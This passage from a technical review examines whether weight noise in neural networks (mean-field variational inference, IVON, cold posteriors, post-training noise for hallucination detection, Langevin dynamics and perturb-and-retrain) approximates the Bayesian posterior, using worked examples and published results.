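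Some of these peaks are harmless copies. Swapping two hidden units, together with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, so 50 hidden units can be arranged in 50! equivalent ways. A q that perfectly matched one arrangement would be about 148 nats from the posterior and still make perfect predictions. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't always mean the uncertainty estimates are bad. The harm comes from omitting solutions that fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. Gillis and Trappenberg report that methods covering several such solutions consistently give the best uncertainty estimates.

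The posterior may also be more complicated than a set of isolated peaks. Izmailov and colleagues found that a single HMC chain produced quite varied predictions, even though such a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks. They infer that the posterior contains large connected regions of complicated shape. Even if there were only one such region, an independent Gaussian would miss much of it.

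HMC isn't a perfect reference. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the same samples and found that the accuracy of the three chains differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted images, so each chain seems to have explored a different part of the posterior. Being close to the posterior also isn't always useful. On corrupted images, HMC averaged 71% accuracy, while mean-field noise averaged 75%. Mean-field noise was also better calibrated on the ordinary test images, where HMC was too cautious.

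### Learned noise in large networks

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) largely answered the long-standing practical objection that learned noise made large networks worse. It used an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which learns a noise size for every weight during training and takes about as much compute to run as Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks.

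IVON doesn't adjust the noise size by following its gradient, as Bayes by Backprop does. It calculates the size from the curvature of the loss, h:

s = 1/√(n(h + δ))

Here δ is the strength of the weight decay, and n is an effective number of training examples, normally equal to N. When the loss is sharply curved, small changes in the weight increase it a lot, so the weight gets little noise. In the one-weight network with 10 observations, h = 1 and δ = 0.1, so the formula gives s = 1/√11 ≈ 0.30, the exact posterior standard deviation. In the two-weight example, the formula gives the same mean-field variance as before, 1/11.

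The program estimates the curvature from the noise. At each step, it draws weights m + z, calculates the gradient there and multiplies it by z/s². If the loss is curved, the gradient increases with z, and the average of this product equals the average curvature. The estimate needs only the gradient that training already calculates.

Shen and colleagues trained language models with the GPT-2 design on about 49 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to unseen text. With 773 million parameters, it was 12.6 for IVON and 13.0 for AdamW, a common version of Adam. With 125 million parameters, it was 17.9 and 18.1. Image classifiers improved too:

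| Network and data | Training and prediction | Accuracy (%) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | AdamW | 75.16 | 0.066 |
| | Stochastic gradient descent | 76.63 | 0.038 |
| | IVON, mean weights only | 77.30 | 0.035 |
| | IVON, 64 noisy passes | 77.46 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | AdamW | 64.12 | 0.278 |
| | Stochastic gradient descent | 74.46 | 0.113 |
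| | IVON, mean weights only | 74.51 | 0.152 |
| | IVON, 64 noisy passes | 75.14 | 0.021 |

The rows for IVON separate the effect of noise during training from its effect at prediction time. Most of the accuracy gain on ImageNet remains when the noise is switched off at prediction time. Keeping it on mainly improves calibration, and reduces calibration error on CIFAR-100 by a factor of seven. So the learned noise contains useful information about confidence.

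A method can be better calibrated without matching the posterior more closely, as the HMC results showed. On CIFAR-10, IVON and MC dropout both had a calibration error of 0.008, even though their distributions over the weights are very different. IVON was more accurate, at 92.7% against 91.9% for MC dropout. Bayes by Backprop did worse than both on both measures, with 91.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.053.

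An earlier version of IVON won both tracks of a 2021 competition that scored methods by how close their predictions were to those of a sampled reference posterior. But the winning entry combined several separately trained IVON models, which can cover several peaks of the posterior, so the win is better evidence for combining learned noise with multiple solutions than for using a single set of independent noise. Shen and colleagues plot an example in which IVON's uncertainty widens between clusters of data. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Foong and colleagues, which applies only to networks with one hidden layer, but a single example can't establish how often this happens in deep networks.

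The gain in accuracy may have a different cause. Noise steers training toward regions where the loss is flat, and solutions there often work better on new data. Shen and colleagues suggest this as a partial explanation. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) supports it with the finding that IVON consistently settled in flatter regions than Adam typically does. This benefit doesn't require q to resemble the posterior.

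Later work mostly uses IVON as a better optimiser or to produce more varied outputs. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) uses it to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and notes that lowering n at prediction time makes the outputs more diverse. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) found that IVON worked poorly at larger learning rates when continuing to train a 125-million-parameter GPT model. The paper's gradient correction helped there and modestly improved fine-tuning, but it increased running time.

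*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) uses the learned noise to help language models explore during training. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. The paper's best method draws four sets of noisy weights for each problem and uses each set to write four of the 16 solutions. Compared with the ordinary method, this raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 42.99 to 44.04 for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and from 45.37 to 46.88 for a Qwen model of the same size. Judging by the reported standard errors, the Olmo gain could be chance, and the Qwen gain is less likely to be. When a single set of noisy weights wrote all the solutions, Olmo scored 42.73, slightly below the ordinary method.

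These scores measure how useful the variety is, but the noise that produces it can differ in size from what the data imply. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tune n, and mention a billion as a common value. Their mathematics dataset has about 17,000 problems. At the same curvature and weight decay, using a billion for n instead of 17,000 makes the noise about 240 times smaller. The curvature still determines which weights get more noise than others, but the user sets the overall scale.

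## Does the Bayesian reading survive ordinary training, or noise added afterwards?

Setting IVON's n far above the size of the dataset treats the data as stronger evidence than they are. People make many such adjustments because they tune training for good predictions, not to match a posterior. Some adjustments only change the prior or likelihood that the objective implies, but after others, no combination of prior and likelihood fits the objective.

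### Weight decay and early stopping

With noise of fixed size, any positive weight decay corresponds to some prior, so tuning the decay on validation data doesn't invalidate the objective. But keeping the same decay as the dataset grows narrows the prior, which shouldn't depend on the amount of data. In a classifier, a decay of 0.0005 means a prior standard deviation of 1 with 1,000 examples and 0.1 with 100,000.

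The optimiser can also break the match. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, but it doesn't divide the decay. Where training settles, weights with larger gradients are therefore effectively penalised more. A matching prior would need a different width for each weight, determined by the data.

Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, where the variational argument applies. In the one-weight network with ten observations, gradient descent from m = 0 with a step size of 0.1 gets to 1.38 after ten steps, on its way to 2. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.41 instead of 1 would have made 1.38 the best value, so here stopping early acts like a narrower prior. The comparison is less helpful with many weights. Training moves quickly in directions that the data determine well and slowly in the others, so the matching prior would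 depend on the data, the step size and the starting weights. If training also adjusts the size of the noise, stopping early can leave it close to its initial value.

### Counting the evidence more than once

A common change to the ELBO is to multiply the KL divergence by a number κ below 1. With noise of fixed size, this barely affects the Bayesian reading. The means enter the KL divergence only through weight decay, so κ = 0.1 has the same effect on training as a prior about 3.2 times as wide. When the noise size is learned, κ also weakens the entropy term. In the one-weight network, κ = 0.1 has the effect of counting each of the ten observations ten times, which reduces the best noise size from 0.30 to 0.10, the right size for 100 observations.

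The same adjustment is possible without variational inference, by raising the whole posterior to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

T is the temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1, and a lower T gives a narrower distribution, called a cold posterior. In the one-weight network, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 leaves the mean at 2 and reduces the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.095.

Cold posteriors became a problem for Bayesian deep learning when Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that they predict better than the real one. They sampled the posteriors of a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a network that judges film reviews, using a Markov chain method. At T = 1, both networks predicted worse than the same network with ordinary training. The image classifier improved greatly below T = 0.1 and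 still did well at 0.0001. The best range for the reviews was about 0.01 to 0.2. (The comparison on reviews slightly favoured ordinary training, because its score came from whichever pass through the data did best on the test set.)

Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that sampled at temperatures below 1, and in two of these the low temperature began as an unintended feature of the code. They also list four variational papers that reduced the weight of the KL term, one to as little as 0.00001.

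This finding complicates the question of whether q resembles the posterior. If the posterior predicts badly, a q with too little noise may predict better than one with the correct amount, and a programmer who tunes the noise for accuracy will then move q away from the posterior.

### Why a cold posterior might predict better

Poor sampling was one possible cause of the effect. Wenzel's team tested their sampler on artificial data drawn from the model itself, where T = 1 has to be best on average, and it was. They thought the prior was a more likely cause, because when they drew weights from the standard normal prior, each resulting network put nearly all the CIFAR-10 images into just a few classes. But changing the width of the prior didn't remove the effect.

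Izmailov and colleagues instead blamed data augmentation, which means training the network on a randomly flipped or shifted copy of each image on each pass. Without it, they found no benefit from a cold posterior. On the film reviews, their samples at T = 1 did better than both ordinary training and an ensemble of 50 networks. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) likewise reports that removing augmentation nearly eliminates the effect in all of Wenzel's examples.

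Data augmentation violates the condition that the loss be a negative log-likelihood. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one copy of an image, and 0.5 and 0.5 for a flipped copy. Training averages the logarithms of these probabilities, which is equivalent to using their geometric means, 0.67 and 0.22. These means add up to 0.89 instead of 1, and their total changes with the weights, so they aren't the probabilities of any model. Averaging the probabilities themselves would give 0.7 and 0.3, which is a valid likelihood.

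Data augmentation also makes the value of N unclear. Ten altered copies of a photograph contain more information than one copy but less than ten separate photographs. If N should be larger than the number of originals, a temperature below 1 corrects an undercount. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) accounts for the correlation between copies and proves that tempering then approximates the correct posterior, matching it exactly in simplified settings.

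But augmentation can't be the only cause. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built several models that include augmentation in a principled way, and cold posteriors still did better. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors alone. Curation matters because dataset makers may keep only images that several people labelled the same way. If three people independently chose the same label, the likelihood should contain that label's probability cubed, which is the same as using T = 1/3 for the likelihood.

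According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a cold posterior can help only when the ordinary one underfits. The paper also defends cold posteriors as fully Bayesian, under a different prior and likelihood. This is easy to see in regression with Gaussian noise, where setting T = 0.1 for the likelihood multiplies the noise precision τ by ten. Classification is harder because the tempered probabilities no longer sum to 1. For example, the squares of 0.9 and 0.1 sum to 0.82, so they need a correction that depends on the weights. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected a similar argument from other researchers.

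The most relevant evidence on weight noise concerns independent noise of learned size. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets without augmentation, using four shapes of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. The two mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, use this kind of noise. Both improved markedly at low temperatures, but even at their best temperatures they had the weakest overall results. Groups of networks that repel each other in weight space hardly changed at low temperatures. The shape of the prior made little difference.

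The mean-field assumption is probably responsible for much of the effect here, because Izmailov's long Markov chains showed no such effect without data augmentation. Cooling offsets the excess uncertainty that this assumption causes on data like the training data, but it makes other errors worse. In the network with two weights, T = 0.52 makes the variance of the prediction at the training input exactly right, but the variance of the difference between the weights goes from 11 times too small to 21 times too small. Cheng and colleagues didn't rule out the prior as a further cause, because they changed its shape but didn't tune its width.

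### Batch normalisation and the scale of the weights

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the input of each hidden unit to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the current batch of examples. Wenzel and colleagues count this among the practices that violate the likelihood. The prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch, so the loss isn't a sum of separate terms, one per example.

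The normalisation also changes what weight decay does. Doubling all the weights into a unit doubles its input and the input's standard deviation, and the normalisation cancels both. The output therefore depends on the direction of the weight vector, not on its length, r. Without noise, weight decay could shrink r toward zero and leave every prediction unchanged.

Noise of fixed size s prevents this, because the same noise turns a short list of weights further than a long one. If the noise is small relative to the weights, it adds roughly as²/r² to the loss, where a is a constant that measures how sensitive the fit is to the direction. Training then minimises

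as²/r² + λr²

The best length satisfies r² = s√(a/λ), so the variance of the noise relative to the squared length is

s²/r² = s√(λ/a)

Making the decay four times as strong therefore doubles the relative variance of the noise. With normalisation, the decay no longer makes the function smoother directly. Priors with s₀ = 1 and s₀ = 10 imply exactly the same distribution over functions, and only the ratio of s to s₀ matters.

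The relative variance of fixed noise therefore falls as 1/√N as the amount of data, N, grows, provided the programmer lowers the decay in proportion to 1/N. With 100 times as much data, the relative standard deviation falls by a factor of about 3, whereas the posterior's would typically fall by a factor of 10. This doesn't apply to MCNI if its noise follows the spread of a layer's weights throughout training, because shrinking the weights then shrinks the noise in the same proportion.

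### Noise as a search for flat solutions

There is an explanation of why weight noise helps that needs no prior or posterior. Let L(m) be the training loss without noise, and let H be its table of second derivatives at m, which describes how the loss curves. For small noise,

L(m + z) ≈ L(m) + ∇L(m)·z + ½ zᵀHz

The noise has mean zero, so the middle term averages to zero. The entries of z are independent with variance s², so the average of the last term involves only the diagonal of H:

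E[L(m + z)] ≈ L(m) + (s²/2) tr H

The trace, tr H, is the sum of the curvatures for the individual weights. Training with noise therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on curvature. This penalty pushes the weights towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights increase the loss only slightly.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁w₂, the correct factor is 1, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) fit perfectly. The trace is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With s = 0.1, the noise adds 0.01 to the loss at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1), so training moves toward (1, 1).

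These two solutions compute the same function, so the flatter one doesn't predict any better. Flatness is useful only when flatter solutions also compute better functions. Many experiments suggest this is common, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

The ELBO's first term is the average fit under noise, so it contains the same curvature penalty. Both explanations therefore predict better accuracy after training with noise. Varying the number of noise draws per training step distinguishes them more clearly. More draws give a better estimate of the ELBO's gradient, so if the benefit came from optimising the ELBO accurately, extra draws should improve accuracy or at least not reduce it.

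*Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* gives a reason to expect the opposite. Gradient descent with step size ρ is unstable where the curvature is above 2/ρ, because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous error. In practice, the largest curvature of a neural network tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/ρ, and then stays near that limit. Weight noise lowers the limit. For a single weight at distance d from the minimum of a quadratic loss, with M draws per step, the average loss falls only if

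curvature < (2/ρ) / (1 + s²/(Md²))

With ρ = 0.1, the limit is 20 without noise. If s and d are both 0.05, the limit falls to 18.8 with 16 draws and to 10 with one draw, so fewer draws make it harder for training to stay in a sharply curved region.

The paper's experiments are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, three kinds of network reached lower curvature and higher test accuracy with fixed Gaussian weight noise than without it. In a further test on one of them, larger noise and fewer draws both lowered the final curvature, although too much noise made training diverge. Heavier-tailed noise gave still flatter solutions and better accuracy. These tests calculated each gradient on the full training set, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary training, which already has some randomness from small batches.

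Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, removed the KL divergence and learned the noise from the average loss alone. They trained 34-layer image classifiers with noise only in the first and last layers, and tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 noise draws per step. One draw gave the flattest solutions and the best accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, and accuracy fell steadily as the number of draws rose. The noisy networks were about as accurate as ordinarily trained ones on clean images and more accurate on corrupted images.

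This is good evidence that weight noise can help without a prior, and that some of its benefit comes from the randomness of the training steps. It isn't evidence that the learned noise is the right size. In linear regression, the average loss that Marusic and colleagues use is exactly

‖Xμ − y‖² + ‖XS‖²

where X holds the inputs, y the observed outputs, μ the mean weights and SSᵀ the covariance of the noise. The second term is the curvature penalty. Minimising it removes all noise that affects predictions at the training inputs and leaves the rest at its starting size. In the two-weight example, where the noise may be correlated, the variance of the sum would go to zero instead of the exact 0.095, and the difference would keep whatever variance the programmer gave it. Marusic and colleagues state that their results concern training, and leave the quality of the learned distribution to later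 work.

### Fixed noise in a sleep-scoring study

A current application shows how one of the two claims can hold in practice without the other. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label four-second stretches of brain and muscle recordings from mice as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. One of their nine methods, variational gradient descent, adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance to the weights and biases and learns only the means. They correctly describe its loss as a variational objective and, unlike many users, explicitly convert their weight decay into a prior variance.

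However, Sørensen's team chose the noise size using validation data rather than the ELBO. They tried variances of 0, 0.000001, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001 and kept the one with the best macro F1 score, which averages a measure of correct labelling over the three sleep stages. The score depends only on which stage gets the highest probability, not how high that probability is. They chose a variance of 0.0001 for the CNN-GRU network and 0.00001 for U-Sleep, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.01 and about 0.003. Maximizing the ELBO could never have led to a variance of zero, because the entropy term rules it out.

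They tested the networks on mice like those in the training data and on five unfamiliar groups, which differed in laboratory, genes or species. The table gives averages over the unfamiliar groups. The log score is the average log probability the network gave to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | U-Sleep, F1 (%) | U-Sleep, log score | CNN-GRU, F1 (%) | CNN-GRU, log score |
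|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.0 | −0.481 | 77.1 | −0.423 |
| Fixed noise | 75.2 | −0.473 | 79.2 | −0.356 |
| Learned noise | 79.6 | −0.415 | 77.4 | −0.390 |
| Ten separate networks | 82.1 | −0.299 | 79.7 | −0.347 |

Fixed noise helped CNN-GRU but made almost no difference to U-Sleep, where the F1 score had a 95% interval of ±6.2 points. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since the noisy networks made about 85 passes through the data and the ordinary ones made 57. The comparison also didn't test the noisy networks with the noise switched off at prediction time, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from flatter solutions and how much from averaging noisy predictions.

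On familiar mice, fixed noise raised the calibration error from 1.7% to 3.7% for U-Sleep and from 1.5% to 2.6% for CNN-GRU, even though accuracy rose slightly. The predictions also became less certain, so the networks were probably underconfident, as independent noise tends to make them on familiar data. Learned noise led to even larger calibration errors, 7.3% for U-Sleep and 3.8% for CNN-GRU.

The spread gave mixed results in recognising unfamiliar recordings. The study ranked recordings by the average uncertainty of their predictions. With CNN-GRU, an unfamiliar recording ranked as more uncertain than a familiar one 75% of the time after ordinary training and 81% of the time with fixed noise. With U-Sleep, this happened 72% of the time in both cases.

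Sørensen and colleagues also tuned the starting variance of the learned noise. If training had fully optimised the ELBO, this starting value should have mattered little. If it has to be tuned, the programmer may be choosing the final noise size indirectly, through the starting variance and when training stops.

### Noise added after training

Some methods add noise to a trained network only at prediction time. These methods don't fit q to the data. Training optimizes the weights for a network without noise, and the programmer then chooses the noise to add around them.

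Such noise has a variational justification if we keep the trained weights as the mean of q and choose only s, by maximising the ELBO. For small noise, the best s follows IVON's formula, with n equal to N and the average curvature over all the weights in place of each weight's own. This is a very limited form of variational inference because only s can be adjusted, so it has all the faults of equal, independent noise in a larger network, but at least the data and the prior determine s.

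In *PEP: Parameter Ensembling by Perturbation*, Mehrtash and colleagues (2020) add Gaussian noise of a single variance to all the trained weights and average the predictions of the resulting networks. They pick the variance that gives the validation data the highest likelihood. On standard image classifiers, they report small gains in accuracy and sometimes larger ones in calibration.

Validation likelihood is a more suitable criterion than an F1 score because it rewards a sensible spread. Suppose that in the one-weight network with τ = 1, the true weight differs from the trained one by 0.2. With plenty of validation data, the best noise size is then 0.2, so the method measures the trained weight's actual error. Over many datasets, the typical size of that error equals the posterior standard deviation. But in a network with many weights, a single noise size has to cover errors that differ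 in size between directions, and it will fit the directions that affect predictions on inputs like the validation data.

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) add noise to trained language models to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. They have the model answer the same question ten times, with new noise each time, and measure how much the answers disagree. More disagreement suggests that the majority answer is wrong.

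They write the assumed q as a product over the model's parameters. Most parameters stay at their trained values, and a chosen subset gets independent, bounded noise. They argue that a posterior narrows as data accumulate, so for a model trained on a huge amount of text, a narrow distribution around the trained weights should be a reasonable proxy for the posterior. This argument is weak because data narrow the posterior only in directions that affect the fit, as the two-weight network shows. It also doesn't determine how narrow q should be.

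Putting separate noise on the weights would require a different model for each answer, so Liu and colleagues move the noise to the activations, the values that the hidden units pass on. They start from a unit that receives inputs hⱼ through weights θⱼ and has a bias b. If every weight gets the same shift ε, the total input to the unit is

Σ(θⱼ + ε)hⱼ + b = Σθⱼhⱼ + (b + ε Σhⱼ)

So shifting all of a neuron's weights by the same amount has the same effect as shifting its bias by that amount times the sum of its inputs. They assume this sum is similar for all examples, so they replace the weight noise with bias noise, which they approximate by adding noise to the activations.

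The step doesn't work for independent weight noise. With 100 inputs that all equal 1, shifting every weight by s changes the total by 100s, while independent shifts of that size typically change it by 10s. If half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the shared shift cancels, but the independent shifts still change the total by about 10s. The activation noise therefore loses most of weight noise's dependence on the input.

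Liu and colleagues also made the noise one-sided, drawing it uniformly between 0 and α, because the activations tend to be positive in most of these models. With α = 0.07, the noise has a mean of 0.035 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so q is centred well away from the trained model, which is at its edge. Each answer uses a single draw, as it should if each answer comes from one sampled model. But the same draw also applies to every selected layer, although the assumed q has independent noise for each parameter. Because the noise leaves most weights fixed, this q is also singular relative to a Gaussian prior.

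Still, the method works. Liu and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CSQA) and trivia (TriviaQA). They compared the usual random choice of each next word with the same procedure plus added noise. The score was how often a question the model got wrong showed more disagreement among its answers than one it got right, where 50% is chance. Noise raised the average score in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, with mean gains of 4.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. In the case they studied most closely, a Llama 2 model on GSM8K, the score rose from 71.6% to 76.1% and the accuracy of the majority answers didn't fall.

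Liu and colleagues tuned α separately for each dataset using its validation results, which makes it hard to read these gains as posterior inference. For one Mistral model, the best values were 0.03 for GSM8K, 0.07 for CSQA and 0.01 for TriviaQA. A posterior depends on the data that trained the model, which were the same in all three cases, so its width can't change with the questions the model is asked later.

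The departures from the assumed q didn't lower accuracy either. On GSM8K, a Llama 3.2 model scored 76.5% without noise, 80.2% with independent noise in each layer and 82.7% with the same noise in every layer, which contradicts the product form. On CSQA, accuracy was 70.7% without noise, 72.3% with mean-zero noise and 72.8% with one-sided noise.

A simpler explanation is that wrong answers are often less stable than right ones, so many kinds of disturbance can expose them. Liu and colleagues also tried shuffling the worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. With Llama 3.2, shuffling raised the TriviaQA score from 77.4% to 78.3%, almost as much as noise did (78.5%), and the CSQA score from 70.7% to 72.1%. On GSM8K, shuffling didn't help but noise added six points, so the kind of disturbance matters for some tasks.

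## Which ways of adding noise do sample the posterior?

The methods covered so far discard the noise after each forward pass, and its size is set by the programmer or by an optimiser restricted to a simple family of distributions. In two older methods, the prior and the likelihood determine the noise's size and where it goes. Langevin dynamics adds noise to every weight update and leaves it in the weights. Perturb-and-retrain adds noise to the training targets and the prior, then trains a new network for each draw.

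### Noise that stays in the weights

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with a random kick at each step. In the version used by Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, a step of size ε changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2) ∇ log[p(D | w) p(w)] + η,  η ~ N(0, ε)

The gradient moves the weights towards more probable values, and the noise η moves them in random directions. The variance of the noise has to equal the step size, so the programmer can't choose it separately.

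In the one-weight network with ten observations, the gradient is 22 − 11w, which is zero at the posterior mean of 2. If d is the distance of the weight from 2, each step gives

d_new = (1 − 5.5ε)d + η

After many steps the chain has forgotten its starting point, and the variance V of d is the same before and after a step. The noise is independent of d, so

V = (1 − 5.5ε)²V + ε,  which gives V = 1/(11 − 30.25ε)

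With ε = 0.01, the chain's variance is 0.0935, while the exact posterior variance is 1/11, or about 0.0909. The error approaches zero as the step size shrinks, but smaller steps move the chain more slowly, so it needs more of them to produce the equivalent of one independent sample.

| Step size ε | Long-run variance | Steps per independent sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1254 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0935 | 35 |
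| 0.001 | 0.0912 | 363 |

At ε = 0.01, the noise added in one step has a variance of only 0.01. The weight's variance reaches 0.0935 because noise from earlier steps stays in the weight and fades gradually as the gradient pulls the weight back toward the posterior mean. With N observations, the gradient is N + 1 times the weight's distance from that mean, so more data narrow the spread without any change to the noise.

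### Minibatches and large datasets

Each of these steps uses the whole dataset, which is too slow for most networks. Welling and Teh instead estimate the gradient from a small random batch, as ordinary training does. This adds unwanted noise to the update, with variance proportional to ε². The deliberate noise has variance ε, so the unwanted noise becomes negligible in comparison when the steps are small. Their argument that the chain converges to the posterior requires step sizes that fall to zero, with an infinite sum (so the chain can travel any distance) and a finite sum of squares.

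In practice, people usually keep the step size constant. Suppose the ten observations have a variance of 1 and each step uses one of them, chosen at random. With ε = 0.01, this random choice adds 0.0025 to the variance of each kick, which raises the long-run variance from 0.0935 to 0.117.

The problem gets worse with more data if the step size is proportional to 1/N, the usual choice. At N = 100,000 and ε = 0.000001, the chain has a standard deviation of 0.16, about 50 times the exact value of 0.0032. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018) proves that this happens in linear regression with one weight. It also shows that, under smoothness conditions and for a posterior with a single, well-defined peak, the minibatch chain behaves much like ordinary stochastic gradient descent, while the full-gradient chain gets closer to the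 posterior as N grows.

One remedy they analyse is to subtract from each example's gradient its value at a fixed point near the posterior's peak. In the one-weight network this removes the batch noise completely, because moving the weight changes every example's gradient by the same amount. But a deep network has no single peak to use as the fixed point. Taking smaller steps or larger batches also works, but the total computation then grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Welling and Teh, who wrote that their method is "not a silver bullet", had already estimated that crossing the posterior once takes about as much computation as a full pass through the data.

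### Getting from one solution to another

A chain also has to visit every region where the posterior probability is high. Welling and Teh's first demonstration used a model with two parameters, fitted to 100 data points, whose posterior had two peaks. Their estimate of the posterior was very accurate, but it took a million steps.

When peaks are further apart, a chain that starts at one can be practically unable to reach another. The posterior for the weight discussed earlier has peaks at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The density at zero is about two billion times lower than at either peak, so a chain with small steps would almost never cross. The time needed to escape a peak typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier.

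The usual answer is to run several chains from different starting points. This finds more peaks of the posterior but doesn't weight them correctly. If one peak holds 90% of the posterior probability and the other 10%, but training is equally likely to end at either, about half of the chains will sample the less probable peak.

### Why ordinary training is not sampling

Since minibatches already make training noisy, ordinary training might seem to sample the posterior without any added noise. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when this is approximately true. If the learning rate stays constant, the weights don't settle at the minimum but keep moving around it, and the learning rate controls how far they spread. Mandt and colleagues assume that

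- the gradient noise is Gaussian,
- its covariance is constant near the minimum,
- the steps are small enough to approximate continuous motion, and
- the loss is roughly quadratic where the weights move.

They then derive the learning rate that brings the distribution of the weights closest to the posterior. For the one-weight network, with one observation per step and the average loss, this rate is 0.2. At that rate, the theory predicts a variance of 0.0909, the same as the posterior's. The actual variance is 0.102, because the theory assumes smaller steps. Halving the learning rate reduces the actual variance to 0.048, so the match depends on tuning the rate. Lowering the rate towards zero during training, as is common, eventually removes the variance altogether.

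With more weights, the direction of the noise matters too. In the network that computes (w₁ + w₂)x, each example's gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient noise changes only their sum. Weight decay shrinks their difference to zero and the noise doesn't restore it, but the difference has a variance of 2 in the exact posterior. Because gradient noise comes from the data, it can't produce uncertainty in directions the data don't constrain. Mandt and colleagues exclude this case by assuming there is noise in every direction, and they suggest adding a little artificial noise to guarantee that there is.

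Even then, a single learning rate is generally not enough. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that stochastic gradient descent would be a form of Langevin dynamics if the gradient noise were constant and equal in all directions. Mandt and colleagues correct for unequal noise by multiplying each gradient by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix, which gives the exact posterior under their assumptions. For a network with 11 million weights, that matrix would have more than 100 trillion entries.

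A recent sampler makes this idea more practical. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), Sommer, Diao and colleagues fix the speed of movement through weight space, so the noise changes only the direction. If the noise is equal in all directions, it leaves the target distribution unchanged whatever its strength, at least in continuous time. Unequal noise still causes bias. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian, their measure of squared bias rose from 0.003 with equal noise to 0.50 with correlated noise, and correcting for the noise covariance reduced it to 0.055. For large networks, the full correction takes too much computation, so they only rescale each weight separately, which leaves some bias. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) also estimates the batch noise during the run so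 the sampler can account for it.

### Perturb the data and retrain

Perturb-and-retrain draws samples without a Markov chain. For each sample, the programmer adds noise of variance 1/τ to every training target, draws a new centre for the prior from the original prior, and trains the network to the minimum of the resulting loss. Every further sample requires new draws and another training run.

In the one-weight network, the loss for one run is

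½ Σₙ (yₙ + eₙ − w)² + ½(w − a)²

where a is the new centre of the prior, and a and all the eₙ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (Σyₙ + Σeₙ + a)/(N + 1)

The average of w over the draws is Σyₙ/(N + 1), which is the posterior mean. The numerator contains N + 1 independent random terms, each with variance 1, so the variance of w is

(N + 1)/(N + 1)² = 1/(N + 1)

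This is the posterior variance. A sum of Gaussian terms is Gaussian, so each retrained weight is an exact, independent sample from the posterior.

Both kinds of noise are needed to sample the posterior. With ten observations, the posterior variance is 0.091, but noise on the targets alone gives a variance of 0.083, and noise on the prior's centre alone gives 0.008.

*A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference* (2020) shows that the result extends to any linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. It can therefore be applied to a network's linear approximation around the trained weights. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) obtains posterior samples for such models by optimisation, running 32 in parallel.

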